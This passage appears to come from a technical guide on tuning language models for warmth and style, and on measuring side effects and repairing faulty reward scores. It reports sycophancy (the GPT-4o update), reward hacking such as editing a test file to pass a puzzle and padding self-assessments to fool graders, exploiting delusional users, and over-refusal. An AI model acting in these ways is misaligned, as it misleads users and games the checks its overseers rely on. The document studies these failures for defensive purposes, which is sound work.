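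Other evidence suggests that a model can be warm without losing accuracy. In the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm system prompt made Llama 70B slightly more accurate in every condition where the user hadn't suggested a wrong answer. A warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user was wrong. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested role-playing personas in 13 models and found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of them. But models were usually less sycophantic with a persona than without one.

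Most likely, the models learned some agreement along with kindness from the warm examples, and fine-tuning did some damage of its own. An unavoidable trade-off between warmth and accuracy is possible, but nobody has shown one. To find out, a team could tune models with several datasets and at several strengths, then plot blinded readers' ratings of each model's warmth against its accuracy when the user is wrong.

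If models tuned on neutral replies lose just as much accuracy, the developers should change the data or tune more lightly, and can keep warmth as the target. If examples of kind disagreement produce equally warm models with fewer errors, the problem was in the original examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies from skilled therapists. If every method loses about the same accuracy for the same warmth, the trade-off is real and no new warmth score will remove it. The developers then have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and could reserve the warm manner for conversations where people want support. The warmth score is the problem only if the readers don't find the tuned models any warmer.

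### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed most of the company's checks before launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the thumbs-up reward was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

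Testing each change separately can miss flattery that training encourages only when the changes are combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward takes one point off a flattering reply, the thumbs-up signal adds 0.6 and another change adds 0.5. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the total reward by 0.4 or 0.5 points, so training discourages it. With both, flattery raises the total by 0.1 points, and training begins to encourage it. Tests of traits that were not meant to change therefore need to cover the combined model that users will get.

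OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't asked its testers to look for sycophancy and had no test for it among its launch checks, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the evaluations and A/B test, despite the testers' concerns.

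The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A flattering model can be expected to do well in A/B tests. Cheng (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The replies also made them more convinced that they were in the right.

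OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings as a measure of helpfulness, but the measure was faulty because people also approve of flattery. Developers can find this kind of fault by comparing the ratings with a better measure of helpfulness, and can then correct or replace them. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy. The A/B test may have accurately shown that users liked the update, and a larger one would only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision. A dashboard doesn't show that a measurement is missing, so developers have to find the gap by listing what could go wrong and listening to people who have used the model.

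OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and that it might let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the missing test, but they don't by themselves stop a thumbs-up reward from favouring flattery.

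### How training one character changes the others

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether tuning a model for one of eleven characters also changed its other traits. It used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B from the open character-training project, each tuned on a constitution for a trait such as humour, sarcasm or sycophancy. The researchers scored every version against all eleven constitutions.

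Their scoring method comes from Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*. Two models answer the same moral dilemma without seeing the constitution. A third model, which doesn't know who wrote the answers, considers how well each fits the constitution and picks one or declares a tie. All the models take turns as judges, including the tuned versions, the original and three larger models such as GPT-4o. From many such choices, the method estimates a matrix T that records how strongly each judge favours each model, with every row adding up to 1. The scores t then satisfy

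$$t = tT, \qquad \text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$$

where N is the number of models. A model's score is the average support it gets from the judges, and judges who score well themselves count for more. Chang and colleagues found that the results agreed closely with human judgements.

Training a model on a constitution raised its rating for that constitution by an average of 156 points over the original model, giving it about 2.5 times the original's share of the support. The sycophancy rating rose most, by 241 points. The goodness rating rose by only 15, probably because Qwen's makers had already trained the original model to be helpful and honest.

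Goodness was also the trait that training on other characters lowered most. All ten of the other characters reduced it, even the loving one. The constitutions may partly explain this. Under the goodness constitution, the model should be honest even when the truth is hard to hear, while under the loving one it should avoid harshness and judgement. A model that followed the loving constitution exactly could therefore score lower on goodness, much as a warm model might hesitate to correct a sad user.

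The most alarming result, the sarcastic model's misalignment score, is probably less serious than it looks because the judges seem to have taken irony literally. The model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, which is about secretly harming users, while the model trained to be misaligned gained only 115. In one dilemma, an AI system could hide its growing control of a city's traffic from officials. The sarcastic model mocked the idea with "nothing says 'ethical governance' like hiding" it, and the judge recorded a preference for concealment. In another, the model suggested a proper fail-safe instead of stealing money, and the judge still called the reply misaligned.

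This looks like a measurement error, although the sarcastic model may also have become somewhat worse. To check, the researchers could have someone restate each reply's advice in plain words and show the judge only the restatement. If the sarcastic model still scored high for misalignment, the problem would be its advice and not its tone.

*Side Effects of Character Training* also tested the original model with each constitution as a system prompt, and the side effects differed from those of training. The misalignment prompt raised the goodness score because the model declined to follow it and gave careful ethical advice. The mathematical prompt lowered the mathematical score by 26 points, whereas training raised it by 223. Prompting a model with a persona is therefore a poor way to predict the side effects of tuning. All these results come from one small model and 200 dilemmas about AI systems,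 so the pattern may differ in everyday conversation.

### A minimum panel of tests

Developers can't check for every side effect, but a fairly small set of tests would cover the failures described here. They should run these tests on the untuned model, the tuned model and, if resources allow, a model tuned on the same conversations in their original style.

| Test | What to count |
|---|---|
| Factual questions answered in free text | Errors and refusals, separately |
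| The same questions from a user who is sad, wrong or both | Correct answers that change to the user's wrong one |
| Requests that put pressure on the model to mislead | Statements that contradict what it says when asked neutrally |
| One quarrel described from each person's side | Cases where the model tells both people they are right |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound risky | Harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused |
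| Maths, coding and the product's main tasks | Correct results |
| Questions that ask how sure the model is | The gap between confidence and accuracy, which a penalty on length can widen |
| Open-ended use by people who didn't do the tuning | Anything that seems wrong, even if they can't say why |

The last test is for finding missing measurements. Each of the others needs a limit on how much worse the tuned model may get, and the team should set these limits before training, when nobody has a promising model to defend. The limit should depend on the harm errors could do. Half a point more errors might be acceptable for a medical assistant, while several points could be acceptable for a model that writes party invitations. The limit should also take the starting error rate into account, because a small loss in points can be a large relative increase in errors. GPT-4o lost 4.1 points on plain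 questions, and its error rate rose by about half, from 8.2% to 12.2%.

Both models should answer the same questions. Let b be the share that only the tuned model gets wrong and c the share that only the untuned model gets wrong. The loss of accuracy and its standard error over n questions are

$$\text{loss} = b - c, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The model passes if the loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the limit. This is stricter than checking that the drop is not statistically significant, which is often the result in a small test even when the harm is real. In an invented example, the limit is 5 points, b is 8% and c is 5%, so the measured loss is 3 points. With 500 questions, the true loss could plausibly be as high as 5.6 points, so the model fails. With 2,000 questions, that upper figure falls to 4.3 points, so the model passes.

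A strict limit requires a large test. Suppose the limit is a 2-point drop in accuracy, and tuning corrects the model's answers to 5% of the questions but makes its answers to another 5% wrong, so overall accuracy doesn't change. The test then needs about 1,500 questions to give the tuned model an 80% chance of passing. If the panel has ten independent tests like this, the model has only an 11% chance of passing all of them. With about 4,000 questions in each test, that chance rises to roughly 90%. A team that can't run that many questions should accept looser limits on the less important tests, and decide in advance which failures block a launch and which only call for a closer look.

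Each condition needs its own limit, because an average can hide a large drop in one of them. Llama 8B would have passed almost any limit on plain questions, but it lost 15 points when the user was both sad and wrong. The procedure should also cover more than one training run, since a single run may do unusually well or badly by chance.

The team also needs a rule for complaints that no test confirms, like those from OpenAI's testers. One workable rule is to delay the launch until someone has turned the complaint into a test and run it on both the old and new models. For example, if a tester says that a model feels too eager to please, showing both models flawed plans would probably settle the question within a day.

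## Repairing the score and testing again

When tests reveal a tic or a loss of accuracy, developers usually change the score and tune again. The obvious change is to deduct points for whatever the model has overdone, such as long replies, exclamation marks or mentions of goblins. The feature then becomes less common, but the model can get worse in a way that the deduction doesn't penalize.

### What a length penalty did to accuracy

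Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the most familiar repair, a penalty on length. They tuned Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning on ordinary user prompts, with an open reward model as the judge. The training score was

$$\tilde R = R_{\text{judge}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the reply and λ sets the size of the penalty. They trained four models at each of three values of λ, changing only the random seed.

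| Measure | Untuned | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free text) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence in the trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

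With the larger penalty, replies became shorter and multiple-choice accuracy held steady, but the models got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in their answers. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A team that checked only reply length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these changes and called the repair a success. Models tuned without the penalty showed none of these changes, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause them.

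Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, but the drop in accuracy is the larger effect. It accounts for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase in the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The size of the drop is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, and it is this wide mostly because the four models differed from one another. The experiment also covers only one base model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

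The smaller penalty did less damage. It brought replies back to about their original length. The drop in accuracy was within the margin of error, although a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected in only four runs. The larger penalty made replies 22 tokens shorter than the untuned model's. A cautious team would raise a penalty only until the overused feature returns to its pre-tuning level.

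### How the problem moves

Hedges make answers longer, as in "I think it was Lisbon, but I'm not certain" instead of "Lisbon". Under a length penalty, a model can save words by dropping its hedges without lowering the judge's score. According to Lamparth and colleagues, reward models tend to treat confidence as a sign of quality. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the wrong answers.

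A simplified version of their mathematics shows how a repair to one feature can change others. Suppose the score depends on length φ₁, confidence φ₂ and real quality φ₃, each measured in standard deviations among the untuned model's replies:

$$S = a\,\varphi_1 + b\,\varphi_2 + w\,\varphi_3$$

Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in those replies, and σ the correlation between length and quality. If the features are jointly normal, tuning with a KL penalty of strength β raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Deleting the length term from the score therefore changes the tuned model's averages by

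$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\sigma a}{\beta}$$

With a = 0.5, β = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and σ = 0.2, longer replies are usually less confident and slightly better. The repair shortens replies by one standard deviation, raises confidence by 0.4 and lowers quality by 0.2. Confidence rises even though its weight, b, does not change, because the repair removes the effect of the old length bonus, which had been holding confidence down.

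The problem can also reappear in traits other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might also encourage flattery. Sycophancy didn't clearly change in their own experiment, perhaps because the untuned model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user objected. They also cite a test of a similar penalty in which the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. An independent audit of the reward model they used found ten features that raised its score but that a stronger judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

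### Sorting the outcomes of a repair

To classify a repair, Lamparth and colleagues compare a model tuned on the old score with one tuned on the repaired score. ΔJ is the difference in average true quality between the two models. For each unwanted feature j except the one the repair targets, Δⱼ is the difference in that feature's average.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes (every Δⱼ = 0) | Another unwanted feature changes (some Δⱼ ≠ 0) |
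|---|---|---|
| Rises (ΔJ > 0) | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same (ΔJ = 0) | No effect | Substitution, neutral |
| Falls (ΔJ < 0) | Overcorrection | Substitution, harmful |

In practice, a change counts only if it exceeds its margin of error. If trivia accuracy is the measure of true quality, the larger length penalty is a case of harmful substitution. If developers considered the small rise in confidence unimportant, they would call the same result overcorrection. The definition also counts changes in either direction, so a repair that also happened to reduce flattery would be a "contaminated" success. ΔJ therefore matters more than the label when developers decide whether to keep a repair, and they can use the Δⱼ to decide where to look next.

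Two theorems concern what developers must measure to tell success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection apart. The first is about audit sets, which are collections of replies on which developers compare the old score with the repaired one. No score computed on a fixed audit set can reliably separate the four outcomes, even if developers know the true quality of every reply in the set.

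The proof constructs four untuned models that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their replies. All four have the same audit set, score and repair. With a and w positive in the equations above, the outcome depends on ρ and σ. If ρ is zero, the repair succeeds when σ is negative and overcorrects when σ is positive. If ρ is not zero, the repair produces a contaminated success when σ is negative and substitution otherwise. Replies from elsewhere contain no information about the ρ and σ of the model that developers are about to tune.

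The proof shows only that such cases exist, so audit scores can still be a rough guide. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The proof also matters less if the audit set consists of the untuned model's own replies, because developers can then estimate ρ and σ. Even then, ranking accuracy doesn't detect changes of scale. If a repair halves every score, the ranking of replies stays the same, but tuning proceeds as if β had doubled. Developers should report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a repair and adjust β to match.

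The second theorem, the positive counterpart to the first, shows that developers can always identify the outcome correctly if they measure true quality and every listed unwanted feature on the outputs of both tuned models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcome labels depend only on the averages of these measurements. The theorem is still useful as a list of what to measure, and it applies to DPO as well as to reinforcement learning.

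It assumes that the scores and features are bounded and that no feature duplicates another. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text, since a five-word reply can't contain twenty bullet points. Most importantly, someone has to be able to measure true quality. For a style team, that means using blinded readers' ratings of the target style together with the accuracy tests.

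Even when the assumptions hold, an average can stay the same while the model becomes overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others. The theorem also covers only the features on the list, so the most a team can report is what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel".

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better outputs from the tuned model but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured the tuned model's stated confidence.

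A count of zero out of 30 sounds worse than it is, because it mostly reflects what researchers chose to report. Some of those repairs may have worked perfectly well. There are also clear failures, however. One group balanced a reward model's training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, and its accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. (Another group found a drop of only 3.2 points with the same method and dataset.)

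Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two of the repairs with five reward models, each picking the best of 64 replies to a prompt. One repair estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. Across all replies, this cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares replies to the same prompt, and within prompts the size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild bias towards long replies became a stronger bias towards short ones. The effect on quality was small, with win rates within two points of 50%, although one reward model's share of correct picks on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

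The other repair removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. Three of the authors had helped develop it. It did better, improving the chosen replies for four of the five reward models, but its win rate for the fifth was only 46.2%.

If a repair lowers quality, the team can apply it at a quarter, half and three quarters of its full strength and plot quality against strength. If any of these gives higher quality than no repair, the full repair was too strong. If quality is lower at every strength, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and the team should leave it in the score.

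### A discriminator trained on human writing

Early stopping and persona-preserving regularisation limit the damage from a faulty score but do not correct the score. Other repairs change the score without penalising a particular feature.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell example texts from the policy's own writing. It keeps learning as the policy changes. The reward is

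$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the reply passes the main check}] \times D$$

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the reply came from the examples. For a feature z, the ideal discriminator gives

$$D(z) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(z)}{p_{\text{human}}(z) + p_{\text{model}}(z)}$$

This reduces the reward for a tic as it spreads. Suppose people use a stock phrase in 2% of texts. While the model also uses it in 2%, D is 0.5 with or without the phrase. If the model's rate climbs to 40%, D falls to 0.05 for texts with the phrase and rises to 0.62 for texts without it. A fixed judge that favoured the phrase would have kept rewarding it.

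In story writing, the main check was a judge that compared the model's story with a human one. The method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. Tuning on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

The researchers also tried a number puzzle that a model could pass by editing the test file. Tuning on the test result alone led to cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty, while the discriminator reduced it to 1%. With the discriminator, cheating appeared around step 30 and then faded, as one would expect if the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

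A discriminator's weakness is that it uses whatever difference is easiest to detect. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories, the discriminator relied on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They got better results by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another model. Such a description could easily omit a repeated opening line, so a team would still have to count openings. Training was also somewhat unstable, and the story experiment used 25,000 human examples, which a company that has just invented a persona would not have.

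### Rewarding a feature only within the human range

A plain penalty has no natural stopping point, because the model gains by reducing the feature all the way to zero. Developers can instead take a stylometric feature (a countable property of writing, such as sentence length or the share of commas) and penalise only values that are unusual in human texts:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; L - f,\; f - U)$$

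Here f is the feature's value in the reply, and L and U could be its 10th and 90th percentiles in good human examples. The penalty is zero within that range, so making a terse reply terser doesn't improve its score.

If the judge still rewards the feature, however, replies will cluster at the edge of the range. Suppose that human replies run from 120 to 260 words and the judge gives longer replies higher scores. Most of the tuned model's replies may then be close to 260 words. Each would be an acceptable length, but as a group they would be much longer than human replies. A range for single texts would also miss an excess of the ominous stories, since people do write some. Developers can detect both problems by comparing the whole distribution of a feature in the model's texts with its distribution in human texts.

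Using many features at once can also exclude most human texts. If 20 features were independent, only about 1% of human texts would fall within the middle 80% on all of them. A model rewarded for falling within all 20 ranges would write more typically than almost any person, as the Austen model may have done. The ranges should be wide enough that most real examples of the style pass.

### Tuning the prompt so that people can read the exploit

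Unlike a tuned model's weights, a tuned prompt can show in readable form what was learned from a faulty score. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) demonstrates this with an optimiser called GEPA, which runs a model with a system prompt, shows its replies and rewards to a stronger model, and asks that model to improve the prompt. If the new prompt earns higher rewards on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates for further rounds.

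One of Biddulph and Carroll's three tests resembles the sycophancy problem. Users ask about a delusional idea, and the reward favours agreement only if the user's history suggests that they trust AI uncritically. The prompts GEPA found that made the model exploit this usually spelled out the strategy. The strategy appeared less often in the written reasoning of models tuned by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the instructions that encouraged the exploit. The faulty reward went down, the true reward went up, and the model exploited the flaw less often.

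The comparison favours prompts in some ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits simple enough for a model to use without written reasoning, explicitly asked the stronger model to look for exploits in most of the GEPA runs, and told the model that cleaned the prompts what to remove. Prompted personas are also more fragile than trained ones, as the character-training tests showed.

The method may be most useful before tuning, as a search for faults in the score. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many replies as GEPA to finish. A style team could run GEPA against its score for a few hours and read the highest-scoring prompts. If one of them includes an instruction to open every reply by praising the question, the team has found a fault in the score without training any weights.

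### Rubrics with rules against known tricks

Developers who use a written rubric can add a rule against a trick once they have seen it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote long assessments of their own answers to fool the grader, and the researchers proposed adding criteria against this. Wang and colleagues give the general argument for rubrics, which is that reducing a complex goal to a single number makes it easy to score well by superficial means. Separate criteria for dryness, accuracy and self-praise also show developers which part of a score has risen.

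A rule against self-praise penalizes only one feature, so the model can shift to exploiting another, as it did when length was penalized. The rule also covers only tricks that somebody has noticed, and a fixed rubric goes out of date as the model changes. Two newer methods try to address this. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before reinforcement learning begins, while Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step so that the model can't optimize for one fixed list. Neither is likely to remove a bias that the judge applies to every criterion. If the judge scores confident answers too highly on all ten criteria, dropping three leaves the bias in the other seven.

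### Testing the repaired score

A repaired score needs a new tuning run, because the old model's behaviour can't show what the new score will encourage. Developers should tune one model on the old score and one on the repaired score, from the same starting point, with the same settings and several random seeds, and compare their outputs. Best-of-n selection takes less compute and can serve as a first check.

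Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with at least two reference models from different families, because their first theorem shows that the same repair can succeed with one reference model and fail with another. They also recommend reporting, at a minimum, changes in length, stated confidence and sycophancy. The other side-effect tests and new readers' ratings of the style also belong in the report. In the invented example below, a team has added a penalty on parentheses to its score for dry humour. Each figure is the repaired model's average minus the old model's, with its margin of error.

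| Measure | Reference model A | Reference model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses per reply | −2.1 ± 0.2 | −1.8 ± 0.2 |
| Dryness, rated from 1 to 5 by new readers | +0.25 ± 0.12 | −0.05 ± 0.12 |
| Words per reply | −4 ± 6 | −31 ± 7 |
| Stated confidence | 0.00 ± 0.01 | +0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | +1% ± 3 | +2% ± 3 |

The repair succeeded for model A on everything measured. Model B also uses fewer parentheses, but its writing has become terser and more confident without becoming any drier, so the penalty has only replaced one fault with another.

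A long list of features will produce some false alarms. With ten independent features and 95% margins of error, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to change by luck. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms so that they miss fewer real substitutions. A team can remeasure any suspicious feature on new prompts before changing the score again.

### Retiring a test that has guided training

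Each repair also makes some of the evidence unusable as an independent test. If readers notice too many parentheses and the team penalises them, a later fall in parentheses shows only that the penalty works. A judge whose verdicts helped the team choose between two versions of the score is no longer an independent test either.

A workable rule is to stop treating a test as held out once any result from it has changed the training data, the score, the settings or the choice of checkpoint. One of the 30 published repairs clearly broke this rule by using a benchmark to weight its training examples and then reporting results on the same benchmark. The benchmark still showed a 44-point drop in one of its safety categories. Teams should therefore keep running retired tests to catch declines like this, even though a good result on them is no longer evidence of a gain.

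Picking the best-scoring of several repairs inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best checkpoint does. If a team tries ten equally good repairs and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points above the repairs' true score on average.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, show how to withhold some test results from the system doing the optimizing. They had an AI agent revise a benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder for two models. The agent might have exploited those models' particular weaknesses, so Li and colleagues also tested models whose results it never saw, a cheap one after every round and an expensive one only on the version they selected. In one case with detailed human guidance, the two models whose results the agent saw scored 43.5 and 51.2 on the selected version and the cheap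 withheld model scored 39.1, so the difficulty was not specific to the models the agent had worked against.

A style team can follow the same pattern by using a cheap outside judge during training and human readers at the end, as long as nobody adjusts the run based on that judge's results. The team should divide its test prompts into sealed sets before the first repair, open one set per round, and keep at least one family of judges in reserve. Logging every decision that each test influences makes the rule easy to apply. Once the team has opened the last set, it needs new prompts and new readers before it can report another gain.
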